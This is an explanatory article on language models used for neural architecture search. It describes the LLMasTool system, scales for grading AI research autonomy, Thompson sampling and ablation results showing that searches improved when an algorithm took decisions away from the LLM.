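# Language models that edit neural architectures under graded autonomy, and what they show about automating AI research

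## Architecture search, and what it means to give a model more or less responsibility

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automatic search for the neural network structure that performs best on a task within given limits, such as a cap on the network's size or the computation it uses. Until about 2023, search algorithms did this work within boundaries that people set. Researchers then began to use large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that have learned from text and code, answer prompts and can call software tools. An LLM may do very little of a search, such as picking one number in a design that an algorithm has already planned, or nearly all of it, including choosing what to try, running the experiments and writing up the results. The companies that build LLMs face a larger version of this choice about how much to delegate, because their models now do part of the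 research behind the next models.

### What a search has to decide

An architecture is the plan of a network, set before training. It specifies the modules (blocks that each do one kind of computation and may contain smaller blocks), the connections between them, and settings called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers or the width of a layer. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the modules, but does not change the architecture.

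The ZGCM Team's *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a recent example, a language model from two Chinese research institutes with 7.39 billion weights. The model has 32 layers, each containing an attention module, which relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to earlier tokens. In every sixth layer attention covers the whole text, and in the other 27 it reaches back only 128 tokens. Using short-range or full attention is a choice of module, their order in the stack is a choice of connections, and the numbers 32 and 128 are hyperparameters.

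Any architecture search has three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the search can produce. The search strategy determines which to try next. Evaluation gives each candidate a score, usually by training it and testing it on data not used in training. The ZGCM team's choice of attention was a small example. The search space held six designs, and the strategy was to try them all. The team evaluated each by training it on 10 billion tokens and measuring its prediction error, or loss, and its speed. It chose a mix of five short-range layers for every full layer, which was the fastest design at 9,566 tokens per second per processor and matched full attention's loss of 1.93. A three-to-one mix had a slightly lower loss, 1.92, but ran a little slower.

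Trying every possible architecture quickly becomes impractical. NAS-Bench-201, a standard test bed for search methods, uses a repeated cell with six connections, each of which takes one of five operations. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 architectures, which is a tiny search space by the field's standards.

### From reinforcement learning to language models

In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used reinforcement learning to search for architectures, with one network proposing designs and receiving their accuracy as its reward. The same year Esteban Real and colleagues used evolution, which keeps the better designs and mutates copies of them. Both approaches had to train a large number of candidates. From 2018 weight sharing reduced the training required by letting candidates reuse one set of weights, and a method called DARTS made the choice between operations continuous so that ordinary training could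 tune it. Researchers began using LLMs for architecture search in 2023. GENIUS used one to guide a search within a conventional space, and EvoPrompt had a coding model mutate and combine whole designs written as program code.

*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects scores for older methods on NAS-Bench-201. These scores suggest which part of a search limits the result. The task is CIFAR-10, in which a network sorts small pictures into ten classes.

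| Method | Architectures tried | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, a network that people designed | none | 93.97 |
| Random search | 500 | 93.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 500 | 93.85 |
| Evolution | 500 | 93.92 |
| DARTS | shared weights | 54.30 |
| DrNAS, a later relative of DARTS | shared weights | 94.36 |
| GENIUS, with an LLM | 10 | 93.79 |
| Best architecture in the space | | 94.37 |

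DARTS did far worse than random search, so an evaluation that takes little compute can lead a search to a bad design. DrNAS came within a hundredth of a point of the best architecture in the space, so a better search strategy can add almost nothing there, and further gains have to come from a larger space.

LLMs look attractive for searching beyond hand-built search spaces. People build conventional spaces from blocks that they know fit together, so every candidate runs, but the search can only return combinations of those blocks. In open-ended search, which has no such list, most random edits are useless or broken. For example, a module that outputs 64 channels may feed one that expects 128, which crashes the program. An LLM has been trained on a large part of the published designs and can write the code that joins them. It can also propose the kind of change a researcher would think of,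 such as adding a gate to the attention module, whereas an algorithm would have to find the right series of small edits by chance. In the GENIUS row, ten trials did about as well as 500 random ones, which suggests how many trials an LLM might save. This comparison calls for some caution, though, because NAS-Bench-201 dates from 2020, and an LLM's training data may well include descriptions of it and of what works on it.

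Yoshimura and colleagues built LLMasTool to address two recurring problems with using LLMs for architecture search. LLMs still struggle to write complex architectures that run, and they tend to propose designs that are common in their training data, a tendency known as the LLM prior. The two problems probably make each other worse. Code that resembles well-known code is more likely to run, so a search that discards every design that crashes will also tend to discard unfamiliar designs.

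### Three quantities that go by the name of autonomy

Both problems raise the question of how many decisions an LLM should make. Decision responsibility is the share of choices in a piece of research made by the LLM rather than by an algorithm or a person. Graded autonomy means setting that share at several defined levels to compare them. People use "autonomy" for at least three different quantities, and often cite evidence about one in arguments about another.

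The smallest degree of responsibility is over part of a single edit. In LLMasTool, an algorithm sets the outline of each change to a network and the LLM decides the remaining details.

The AI Scientist, a system from 2024, carries out a whole research project. It generates an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, draws the figures, drafts a paper and puts the draft through a simulated review. How much responsibility a system has for a whole project depends less on how many steps it links together than on who chooses the question, who decides to drop unproductive work, and who judges whether the result is true.

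According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI carried out 26% of its research in August 2026, counting work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision. Because this percentage combines many kinds of tasks, it could rise a lot while people still chose every research question, if the tasks AI took over were mostly debugging and running experiments.

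The third quantity, and the one forecasters care about most, is the automation of AI research, in which people hand over AI research and development work to AI systems, partly or fully. In its November 2026 post *Technical primer*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents were writing and running code, repairing research infrastructure and carrying out experiments. In some projects, AI systems were also testing their own ideas. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

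Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems make the next improvements. AISI uses the term only for full automation, where the loop needs no human intervention. In a looser sense, the term covers any process in which each generation of models helps to build the next. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, already described leading companies as working that way. Whether recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore depend on which definition is used.

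### Two scales that use the same labels

Several groups have tried to describe autonomy more precisely with numbered levels. The September 2026 report on *ZGCM-1* has a five-level scale with separate criteria for 11 kinds of development work, including architecture design. *AutoResearch AI*, a May 2026 survey of research automation, has a scale for the whole scientific workflow. Both write their levels as L plus a number, which may lead readers to equate levels that have the same label.

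| Level | *ZGCM-1*, architecture design | *AutoResearch AI*, the whole workflow |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | no such level | People do and check everything |
| L1 | People determine the structure; AI helps with reference material and bits of code | People lead; AI helps with reading, brainstorming and drafting |
| L2 | AI fills in established templates and runs variants that people have specified | AI carries out substantial parts of the work; people verify and accept it |
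| L3 | AI proposes, builds and compares variants; people approve major changes | AI coordinates most of the work; people help with exceptions |
| L4 | AI searches, trains and validates over many rounds, within given targets and resources | AI completes research without people in the routine; outside audit may remain |
| L5 | AI also identifies which architectural directions to research | no such level |

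The ZGCM team puts its own architecture design at L2. Nine core contributors rated each kind of work, and for architecture six chose L2, two chose L1 and one chose L3. Experimentation and monitoring came out at L4, as did deployment. The team's examples fit that split. Without human help, agents studied how data moved through the storage cluster, changed how the training software read it, and sped up training substantially. The attention comparison, by contrast, covered a short list of designs that other groups had already published, which is close to the L2 description.

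These are rough opinions from people rating their own workflow on one fairly small model. Seven of the nine contributors put model evaluation at L4, one put it at L1, and the team's agreed level was L3. The gap between architecture and experimentation looks more reliable. All nine rated experimentation higher than architecture, eight of them by two levels or more, so the gap does not come from some raters being more generous than others. The scale also does not measure quality, so an agent at L4 might produce worse networks than a person using an L1 assistant.

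The most important distinction in *AutoResearch AI* is whether people routinely have to verify a system's output. As long as they do, the system stays at L2, however long its pipeline is. The survey divides L2 into single-step execution, interactive work and complete pipelines, so it includes both Aider, a code-editing tool, and The AI Scientist. It gives each system the lowest level that fits what the system has demonstrated. As of May 2026, the survey judged that evidence for mature L3 systems was limited and that no system had reached L4.

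The two scales can give The AI Scientist quite different ratings. For experimentation, *ZGCM-1* defines L4 as an AI that plans, runs, troubleshoots and analyses successive experiments within given objectives and resource limits. The AI Scientist does roughly that and also generates its own ideas, which is part of the definition of L5, so a rater could fairly give it L4. On the survey's scale it gets L2, because researchers still have to check whether its hypotheses are meaningful and its results hold up. *AgentX* (2026), a paper on agents that improve the recommendation system of the video app Kuaishou, uses a third scale. It sorts automated machine-learning work into three levels and cites The AI Scientist as an example of the highest, "research automation".

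These placements are all correct by their own criteria. The ZGCM criteria classify a system by who acts and who must approve the work along the way, while the survey classifies it by who must vouch for the final result. There is a good case for the survey's stricter rule, since a system can produce a polished paper from a faulty experiment, and the survey finds current systems much weaker at validating and rejecting results than at searching, drafting and coding. But under this rule, a system could move from L2 to L3 purely because its results became more trustworthy, with no change in who chose the ideas. The survey's levels also reveal little about how much human labour a system replaces, since one level covers both a code editor and a paper-writing pipeline.

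Architecture search should be one of the easier places to reach the higher levels of autonomy. *AutoResearch AI* finds autonomy most credible where the output can be run and quickly checked, as a neural network can. Yet the ZGCM team put architecture near the bottom of its list, most likely because testing candidates for a large model takes so much compute. On CIFAR-10, a search can train hundreds of small networks and pick the one that scores best. For a language model with billions of weights, each candidate in the team's comparison took 10 billion tokens of training on eight processors, and the winner then had to hold up in a production run of more than four trillion tokens. With so few trials possible, the choice of what to try matters much more, and people have so far made that choice themselves.

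Both scales also divide the work only between people and AI, with no place for a conventional algorithm that makes its own decisions. This matters particularly for architecture search, because a system like LLMasTool can make one edit after another without human approval, which would count as high autonomy, while the LLM makes only a small part of the decisions. To find out whether the LLM's judgement improves the networks, an experimenter has to shift decisions between the LLM and the algorithm and keep everything else the same.

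## LLMasTool: how the decisions in one architecture edit are divided

Yoshimura and colleagues at Sony Group in Tokyo released LLMasTool in April 2026 and later revised their paper. The system breaks every change to a network into parts, so it can shift decisions between the LLM and an algorithm. In one edit, the LLM may choose the place in the network, the new module and the module's settings. In the next, an algorithm may pick the place and the module at random, and the LLM chooses only the settings.

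A search starts from an existing network and runs in cycles. In each cycle, the system picks a base network from the best it has trained so far (the top five in a search of 100 networks, or the top 25 in a search of 500). It then decides on an edit, applies it, checks the result, trains the edited network and stores the change in accuracy. The main experiments use Qwen3-8B, an open LLM with about eight billion weights. The LLM takes about a minute per cycle, while training a candidate takes 60 to 150 minutes on two of the image classification tasks, so most of the time lost to a poor edit is training time.

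### Collecting modules from existing code

A program collects the modules available for the edits from code written for PyTorch, a common Python toolkit for building neural networks. Every PyTorch module is a class, meaning a template in code, that inherits from a base class called Module, so a fixed rule can find them all. The program parses each file into an abstract syntax tree, the structured form that Python produces from source code before running it, and extracts every class that inherits from Module. The LLM plays no part in this step, so it cannot invent or miscopy a module.

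This yielded 1,422 modules, of which 167 came from PyTorch itself and the rest from three computer-vision libraries (107 from MMCV, 467 from MMPretrain and 681 from timm). They range in size from an activation function, which transforms numbers one at a time, to a complete image classifier.

For each module, the database stores the source code, the number of inputs and outputs, and the constructor arguments with their default values. Constructor arguments are the values a programmer supplies to create the module, such as the number of channels or the filter size. All of them become hyperparameters that the search may change.

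Published designs thus enter the search as working code, so the LLM does not have to write them from memory. But even this open-ended search depends on what people have already programmed. The four libraries lack recent vision models based on Mamba, an alternative to attention, and many of those models need custom GPU code that LLMasTool cannot yet build and manage.

### A network as a tree

LLMasTool represents each network as an architecture tree, in which modules contain smaller modules and the hyperparameters are the leaves. The best network that the search found for CIFAR-10 looks like this in shortened form:

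```
model: ImageClassifier
    backbone: NAS_Backbone
        layer 0: ConvModule (3 channels in, 16 out, filter size 7)
        layer 1: ParallelWithConfig
            branch 1: Conv2d, GELU, EfficientAdditiveAttention
            branch 2: Conv2d, GELU, Conv2d
        layer 2: ContextBlock
        ...
        layer 29: MBConvBlock (64 channels in, 64 out)
    neck: GlobalAveragePooling
    head: LinearClsHead
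```

The backbone extracts features from a picture, the neck condenses them, and the head assigns the picture to a class. Each module has an address, such as "backbone, layer 14", which also covers everything beneath that module in the tree. Any list in the tree, such as the one in the backbone, can grow or shrink.

Real code already has this tree structure. The documentation for PyTorch's *Module* describes modules nested inside other modules. The OpenMMLab project, which produces MMCV and MMPretrain, also has a standard way to turn such a tree into a running network. In its MMEngine library, an entry called "type" names the class to create, and the remaining entries become the constructor arguments, so nobody has to write a new program for the network after editing the tree.

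Most earlier methods for architecture search used a data-flow graph, which records what feeds into what. Graphs can be very precise, but PyTorch code is not written as a graph. Each module defines its internal data flow in its own code, and converting that code into a graph often means rewriting the module. In the tree, a complicated module stays whole as a single node that an algorithm can copy or move.

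Source code can express any network, but it is hard for an algorithm to edit safely, and an LLM may have to reproduce a long program correctly to change one small part. The tree is shorter and less repetitive than code. Yoshimura and colleagues show it to the LLM in the style of OpenMMLab's configuration files to make it easier to interpret.

Because the tree is so simple, it records little about how data moves. To add a branch, LLMasTool needs special modules, such as one that runs two sequences in parallel and adds or multiplies their outputs. A connection from an early layer to a much later one would also need a module whose code provides it. The tree doesn't list the shape of the data at each point, so an algorithm can put any module anywhere but cannot tell whether it will fit. This is the main reason the system needs an LLM, which can read the modules' source code and work out suitable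 settings.

### Edits, tools and checks

The system can make five basic edits, or tree transformations. It can change hyperparameters, swap one module for another, insert a module into a list, delete one from a list, or combine several smaller modules into a composite one.

A sixth operation, "repeat previous", tries the same type of change again after an edit has improved accuracy. For example, the LLM may be prompted to make the same change at a slightly larger magnitude, or to add another copy of a newly inserted module. The LLM writes out the whole new tree because a fixed rule cannot easily identify a similar change. The CIFAR-10 network probably shows the results of this operation. It ends with 11 MBConvBlocks in a row, and their expansion ratio (how far each block widens the data internally) climbs from 2 to 4, 6 and 8.

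Algorithmic tools do much of the remaining work. One lists the address of every module in a tree. Another retrieves modules from the database that match at least one module already in place. Others fetch a subtree, its source code or its default settings, and three more replace, insert or delete a subtree. In a swap, for instance, the LLM returns only its choices, and the replace tool puts the new subtree at the right address.

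When the LLM changes hyperparameters or adapts a network to a deletion, it has to return the full tree, since several settings may have to change together. This brings back some of the risk of free-form generation, so the system has to make sure that the LLM made the intended edit.

Before training, every edited network must pass three checks:

feasible = [it runs] × [it is within the limits] × [the intended edit took place]

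Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a single failure rejects the network. The limits for CIFAR-10 are 1.5 million weights and 0.2 billion arithmetic operations. The third check uses a simple rule to compare values at the relevant nodes of the tree. Suppose the LLM is asked to delete a module but returns a network that still contains it. Without this check, the system would train that network for an hour or more and then wrongly attribute the result to "delete".

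Rejected networks do not enter the history, so a crash does not count against the type of edit that caused it. This makes some sense because a crash uses very little compute compared with a training run. But the history then measures only how often an edit helps when the resulting network passes the checks, so a type of edit that usually fails them can still have a good record.

### Five draws for each edit

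The system settles an edit in five steps, which Yoshimura and colleagues describe as coarse-to-fine decision making:

1. It draws an operation *o*, such as "swap module".
2. It draws a prompt category *c*, which sets how much the LLM will decide.
3. It draws a prompt template *τ* from that category, with blanks for details such as a location.
4. An algorithm fills the blanks with details *φ*, taken from the tree and the module database.
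5. The LLM receives the finished prompt and settles whatever is still open, which gives the complete edit *T*.

In symbols, with *A* for the base architecture and *M* for the module database, the probability of a particular edit is

p(T) = Σ p₁(o) · p₂(c | o) · p₃(τ | c, o) · p₄(φ | c, o, τ, A, M) · p₅(T | c, o, τ, φ, …)

The vertical bar means "given", so p₂(c | o) is the probability of a category once the operation is known. The sum covers every combination of *o*, *c*, *τ* and *φ* because different combinations can produce the same edit, though the system follows only one in any given cycle. The dots in the last factor stand for the other material in the prompt, including source code, default settings and the results of earlier edits.

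The factor p₅ is the distribution of the LLM's answers to that prompt and has no explicit formula. Any LLM prior enters through this factor. The algorithm controls the first four factors. The more they determine about an edit, the fewer edits the LLM can choose between, and the less its preferences can influence the search.

### Three categories of prompt

The three prompt categories, which the paper calls "rely LLM", "inv. LLM" and "mini. LLM", give the LLM different degrees of autonomy. Prompts in the "rely" category draw heavily on what the LLM already knows. In the "mini." (minimal) category, an algorithm makes as many of the choices as it can.

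The paper describes the "inv." category in two ways. In the main text it means exploring in opposition to the LLM's knowledge, which suggests "inverse". The appendix algorithms for swapping and inserting modules label it "involve LLM", which suggests an intermediate level of responsibility. The prompts fit the main text, because the LLM is told to propose an "unexpected module", candidates that few researchers would consider, or hyperparameter values that the search has not tried.

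For swaps and insertions, the algorithm leaves the LLM the same choices under "rely" and "inv.", and the two differ mostly in the wording of the request. When the LLM creates a module, "inv." also limits it to a random subset of PyTorch's basic modules, as "mini." does. The three categories are therefore not evenly spaced in decision responsibility, and the clearest contrast is between "rely" and "mini.".

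What "minimal" means also depends on the edit.

| Edit | "Rely" | "Mini." | The LLM's part in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change hyperparameters | LLM picks which settings to change | Prompt names a type of setting or a direction, such as slightly wider middle layers | Exact values |
| Swap or insert a module | LLM picks the place and the module from lists | Algorithm draws the place, and sometimes the module too | Settings of the new module |
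| Delete a module | LLM picks from five candidates | Algorithm draws the module | Adjustments to the modules around it |
| Create a module | Algorithm draws the place; LLM combines modules freely | Algorithm draws the place and two modules that the design must include | Design of the new module |

Under a "mini." prompt, which gives the LLM minimal responsibility, the LLM still has to design something new when it creates a module, but a deletion leaves it little more than repair work. A search that uses many of these prompts may therefore still leave the LLM a good deal of design work, depending on which operations come up.

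Even "rely" gives the LLM less freedom than its name suggests. In a swap, the algorithm shows the LLM the code of only eight candidate modules, drawn at random from those that match. If the whole database matched, any given module would appear in about one shortlist out of 178. So the LLM can pick familiar modules from the shortlist, but it cannot choose the same famous design every time, as an LLM that writes its own network code could.

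Except in "repeat previous", the prompts for all three categories tell the LLM to look for innovative designs and not to return to modules whose performance is already known, so "rely" is not an instruction to make safe choices. The categories still differ in wording as well as in who decides, so a difference in their results would not by itself show that responsibility was the cause. Swapping modules allows a cleaner comparison because the experimenters can move one choice at a time from the LLM to a random draw.

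### The same swap under high and minimal responsibility

In a made-up example, the base is the CIFAR-10 network above and the first draw selects "swap module". Layer 14 is a BasicBlock, which consists of two convolutions (modules that slide small filters across an image) with a shortcut around them. It takes in 64 channels and outputs 64. The edit will replace it with an MBConvBlock, another module from the database.

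Under high responsibility, the algorithm lists the positions in the network and, depending on the template, offers the LLM all of them or a random five. It then retrieves the matching modules and draws eight at random. The prompt contains the tree, the positions, the source code of the eight modules and a list of earlier edits with their outcomes.

The LLM must first fill in a short analysis of what earlier experiments suggest, which positions have problems or have changed little, the pros and cons of the candidates, and whether their inputs and outputs fit. It then names one module and one position, in this case the MBConvBlock and layer 14.

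Under minimal responsibility, the algorithm draws the position at random. Suppose it also lands on layer 14. The algorithm retrieves modules that match the BasicBlock. Depending on the template, it then either draws eight candidates and has the LLM pick one, or draws the new module itself without using the LLM.

| Decision | High responsibility | Minimal, LLM picks the module | Minimal, random module |
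|---|---|---|---|
| Place | LLM, from all positions or five | Algorithm, at random | Algorithm, at random |
| New module | LLM, from eight | LLM, from eight | Algorithm, at random |
| Hyperparameters | LLM | LLM | LLM |

From here, all the versions proceed in the same way. A second prompt gives the LLM the source code of both modules, the old module's settings and the new module's defaults. The LLM must return the list of defaults with suitable values, and it may not add entries. The replace tool then puts the MBConvBlock at layer 14, and the network goes through the three checks.

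Some of the values are forced, since the new block has to take in 64 channels and output 64. Others, such as the expansion ratio, are open. A ratio of 2 keeps the block small, while a ratio of 8 makes it much larger and could push the network over its size limit. The LLM therefore makes a design decision even when it has the least responsibility. Yoshimura and colleagues leave these settings to the LLM in every version because choosing them at random would mostly produce broken networks.

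### How the system learns which edits to try

The system draws the templates and the details that fill them uniformly at random. For the operation and the category, it also uses the record of earlier edits. If swaps have often helped, it should try more of them, but it should not give up on insertions after two failures. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds.

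LLMasTool's solution is based on Thompson sampling, a method devised in 1933 for clinical trials. For each operation, the system keeps two counts, α and β, which both start at 1. After an edited network is trained, the system adds 1 to α if the network beats its base network and 1 to β if it doesn't. The counts define a Beta distribution, a curve showing the plausibility of each success rate between 0 and 1. Beta(1,1) is flat, so every success rate is equally plausible at the start. The mean of the distribution is α/(α + β).

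Suppose three of the first five swaps improved the network, and one of five deletions did. Swaps then have the distribution Beta(4,3), with a mean of 4/7, or 0.57, and deletions have Beta(2,5), with a mean of 2/7, or 0.29. The system draws one random number from each distribution and chooses the operation with the larger number, so it doesn't always choose the one with the higher mean. With only these two operations, it would choose deletion about 12% of the time. An operation the search had never tried, still at Beta(1,1), would get a larger number than swaps about 43% of the time, because so little is known about it.

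A method that always picks the option with the highest estimated mean can get stuck on the worst one. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, simulate three options with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the worst option succeeds on its first two trials, its estimate rises above the 0.5 that the untried options still have. The method may then keep choosing it forever, because its estimate settles near 0.7 and the others are never tried.

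LLMasTool records only whether accuracy went up, not by how much, because the size of a gain is very noisy. This keeps one lucky training run from dominating the record. The drawback is that a gain of a hundredth of a point counts as much as a gain of five points, so an operation that makes many tiny improvements could look better than one that occasionally makes a large one.

Basic Thompson sampling also assumes that success rates stay fixed, but in architecture search they change. Inserting modules may help a small network a lot, then stop helping as the network approaches its size limit. The system therefore ignores the record with probability ε = 0.5 and picks an operation uniformly at random. In the example with two operations, this would raise the chance of picking deletion from 12% to about 31%.

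Russo and colleagues criticise this kind of uniform exploration because it keeps trying options that have almost no chance of being the best. The objection is fair when the odds are fixed, but if they change, some of those trials are needed to notice that a poor option has become a good one.

For this mixture, the LLMasTool paper cites *Epsilon-Greedy Thompson Sampling to Bayesian Optimization* (Do, Adebiyi and Zhang, 2024). The method in that paper uses ε to switch between ordinary Thompson sampling and a greedier version that averages many samples. Setting ε to 1 therefore gives ordinary Thompson sampling there, but purely random choice in LLMasTool.

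### Why the history has to be pooled

A search of 100 networks provides very little data on which operation and category to choose. Excluding "repeat previous" leaves only about 60 to 70 relevant trials. The five basic operations and three categories form 15 combinations, so each gets four or five trials on average.

Any finer division would leave most cells without data. Hyperparameter changes alone have 21 prompt templates. A network with 30 layers, such as the one for CIFAR-10, has 30 × 1,422 = 42,660 pairings of a layer with a replacement module, not counting the settings. Nearly all of those pairings would keep the same flat Beta(1,1) distribution for the whole search, so sampling would choose among them at random.

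LLMasTool therefore pools its results in a hierarchy. Every swap counts towards the record for swaps, regardless of which module is swapped or where. It also counts towards the record for its prompt category, which the system keeps separately for each operation. The system can then choose an operation based on 12 to 14 trials of each, even though the prompt categories within each operation have far fewer. When Yoshimura and colleagues extended the learning to individual templates, the search did worse, and they attributed this to the history becoming too sparse.

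Even the pooled record contains only five trials. Beta(4,3) has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so the true success rate could plausibly be 0.4 or 0.75. In a search this short, Thompson sampling can influence the choice of edits but cannot establish with any confidence which kind is best. A search of 500 networks provides more data, although by then the early results may describe networks quite unlike the current ones.

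Pooling also discards potentially useful detail, such as which module helped and where. The LLM still receives some of this detail, because the first prompt lists earlier changes and whether performance improved or deteriorated. Entries for swaps, insertions and deletions are generated by fixed rules, while the LLM describes each of the other operations in one short sentence.

This detailed history can influence the choice of place and module only when the LLM makes that choice. A fully random swap ignores the history, so it could put a module back at layer 14 after it has already failed there. Taking decisions away from the LLM removes its bias towards familiar designs, but it also removes the only part of the system that can learn from the details of an earlier edit.

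## What happened when the language model was given fewer decisions

In LLMasTool's experiments, the search found better networks when an algorithm made choices otherwise left to the LLM. Yoshimura and colleagues attribute this to the LLM prior. They argue that an LLM keeps proposing designs like those in its training data, so a search that follows its proposals soon stops improving. The effect looks real for the small LLMs they tested, but the explanation is less certain because the experiments do not separate a bias towards familiar designs from other ways a small LLM can choose badly.

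### Scores on NAS-Bench-201

The main test used three image tasks from NAS-Bench-201: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet16-120 (120 classes, with images shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels). *NADER* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest competitor, a team of LLM agents that read recent papers, propose changes and apply them to a graph of the network. Both systems started from the same ResNet.

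| Network or search | Architectures tried | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet16-120 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, the starting point | none | 93.97 | 70.86 | 43.63 |
| Best in the NAS-Bench-201 space | all 15,625 | 94.37 | 73.51 | 47.31 |
| NADER | 10 | 94.52 | 74.65 | 48.61 |
| NADER | 500 | 94.62 | 76.00 | 50.52 |
| LLMasTool | 100 | 95.08 | 76.52 | 50.43 |
| LLMasTool | 500 | 95.31 | 77.83 | 53.20 |

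LLMasTool's 500-network results come from single runs. Three runs of the 100-network search had standard deviations of 0.22, 0.28 and 0.55 points on the three tasks, so LLMasTool's leads over NADER (0.69, 1.83 and 2.68 points) are probably too large to be due to chance.

The comparison is fairest on CIFAR-100, because NADER ran its 500-network search only on that task and then tested the winner on the other two, whereas LLMasTool has a different winning network for ImageNet16-120. NADER's networks also had to keep the benchmark's overall layout, which LLMasTool was free to change, but NADER's published algorithm scores its candidates on the test images, which would tend to inflate its results.

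Both systems beat the best network in NAS-Bench-201, but the comparison is uneven. Every network in the benchmark (Dong and Yang, 2020) repeats one small cell 15 times in a fixed skeleton, and the cell has only five possible operations: two convolutions, an averaging step, a shortcut and no connection. LLMasTool works under the same limits on size and computation, but it can use a different module at every depth and can add attention. Beating the benchmark's best network therefore shows that the larger space contains better networks, but it is weak evidence about the search strategy. NADER needed only ten networks to do it.

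The training also differs slightly, even though the official recipe is the same. Many of LLMasTool's modules include drop path, a regularisation technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it generalises better. The winning CIFAR-100 network uses drop path in most of its layers, at rates from 0.15 to 0.5, while the benchmark's recipe has none. Dong and Yang list differences in regularisation among the reasons why results from different searches are hard to compare. Some of LLMasTool's gain may come from better training rather than a better structure.

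### Adding the parts one at a time

Yoshimura and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of the system at a time, to find out which parts matter. They used ImageNet-100, a set of larger pictures in 100 classes, and trained every candidate network for one epoch, a single pass through the training pictures. Each search tried 100 networks, and its score is the accuracy of the best one.

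| Version of the search | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting network, a small MobileNetV3 | 24.21 |
| LLM writes the network's code | 28.62 |
| LLM plans each tree edit | 33.44 |
| The same, with a record of earlier edits | 33.45 |
| Several "rely" prompts | 33.26 |
| "Rely" and "inv." prompts, with coarse-to-fine planning | 34.00 |
| "Mini." prompts added | 36.18 |
| "Repeat previous" added | 38.86 |
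| Full system, with pooled Thompson sampling | 40.78 |

The largest step, 4.8 points, came from replacing code generation with tree edits. The LLM still planned these edits, but an algorithm chose the operation at random, and the LLM no longer had to write a whole working network. This step therefore made the task much easier as well as slightly reducing the LLM's responsibility.

The "inv." prompts, which ask the LLM for unusual ideas, came with a gain of only 0.7 points. Adding the "mini." prompts, which take decisions away from the LLM, gained another 2.2 points.

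*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found a similar pattern in product ideas. An agent that repeatedly revised its ideas to make them bolder scored 0.575 for diversity, where a higher score means the ideas are less alike. When people picked the problem and the AI supplied only the solution, the score was 0.739. The LLMasTool ablations measured accuracy rather than variety, but in both studies, letting something other than the model choose where to look worked better than instructing the model to be original.

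Some independent evidence suggests that variety helps automated research. *FML-bench* (2025), a set of machine-learning research tasks for agents, found that agents using the same LLM tended to do better when they explored more varied approaches. When the comparison instead kept the agent fixed and changed the LLM, diversity was no longer decisive, because skills such as reasoning and coding also mattered. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites work by Audran-Reiss and colleagues in which the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its performance on MLE-bench, another test of machine-learning work.

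"Repeat previous" gained 2.7 points even though it gives work back to the LLM, so reducing the LLM's responsibility evidently doesn't help at every step. The LLM seems much more useful for extending a change that has already worked than for deciding where to look next.

### Random choice against the LLM's choice

The cleanest test of the LLM's responsibility used only swaps. It replaced the LLM's choice of where to make the swap with a random choice, and then did the same for the choice of module.

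| Place of the swap | New module | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM, from all positions | LLM, from eight | 29.98 |
| LLM, from five | LLM, from eight | 30.14 |
| Random | LLM, from eight | 34.34 |
| Random | Random | 35.58 |

Choosing both the place and the module at random beat the LLM by 5.6 points. The choice of place accounted for 4.2 of those points, and the choice of module for 1.2.

The LLM prior explains this split only partly. Training on published designs should bias an LLM towards certain modules, but it is less obvious why it should also bias it towards certain positions. The smaller effect of module choice is easy to explain, because the LLM's preferred modules were seldom on its random shortlist of eight. For position, the LLM may have kept choosing the same few parts of the network, such as those that appear early in the prompt. That would narrow the search just as much,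 even without any bias towards well-known architectures.

The way accuracy changed during the searches better fits the explanation based on the LLM's prior knowledge. With the "mini." prompts, accuracy rose more slowly at first but reached a higher level later. An LLM that knows what usually works should help most at the start, and a search that depends on it should stall once the usual ideas are used up. NADER showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-100, gaining 3.8 points in its first ten networks and only 1.35 in the next 490. But returns diminish in most searches, and LLMasTool itself gained only 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 between its 100th and 500th networks.

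Yoshimura and colleagues point out that a normal search makes far fewer than 100 swaps, so the LLM's knowledge matters more for using each swap well. They do not conclude that random choice is always better.

### How much could be noise

The paper reports one number for each version in the ablations, with no sign of repeated runs, and describes the process as "highly stochastic and noisy". It also reports both 36.18 and 34.82 for what seems to be the same search, with all the basic edits and no "repeat previous". Repeating a search could therefore easily change its result by more than a point.

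A test with three sizes of Qwen3 helps to show which results are solid.

| Version of the search | 4 billion weights | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "mini." prompts | 35.52% | 36.75% | 34.52% |
| Full system | 41.26% | 40.78% | 39.97% |

If the size of the LLM makes little difference, each row is roughly three repeats of one search. The row averages, 35.6% and 40.7%, are five points apart, while the standard deviations are about 1.1 and 0.7 points. The full system also scored higher at every LLM size. These results make the benefit of the "mini." prompts the paper's best-supported finding about responsibility.

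The same numbers are too noisy to rank the three LLMs. The full system did slightly worse with larger models, and Yoshimura and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models memorise their training data more faithfully and so have a stronger prior. They add that the pattern may be specific to these three models. Without the "mini." prompts, the middle-sized model did best, which does not fit that explanation.

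Smaller gains in the ablations are also uncertain, including the 1.9 points from pooled Thompson sampling. That result depended heavily on ε, the share of edits chosen without using the record. Accuracy was 34.72% at ε = 0.2, 40.78% at 0.5 and 38.86% at 1, where the record is never used to choose edits. Either learning from the record lowers accuracy unless many choices stay random, or chance affected some single-run results more than the model-size test suggests.

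### Whether short training favoured unusual designs

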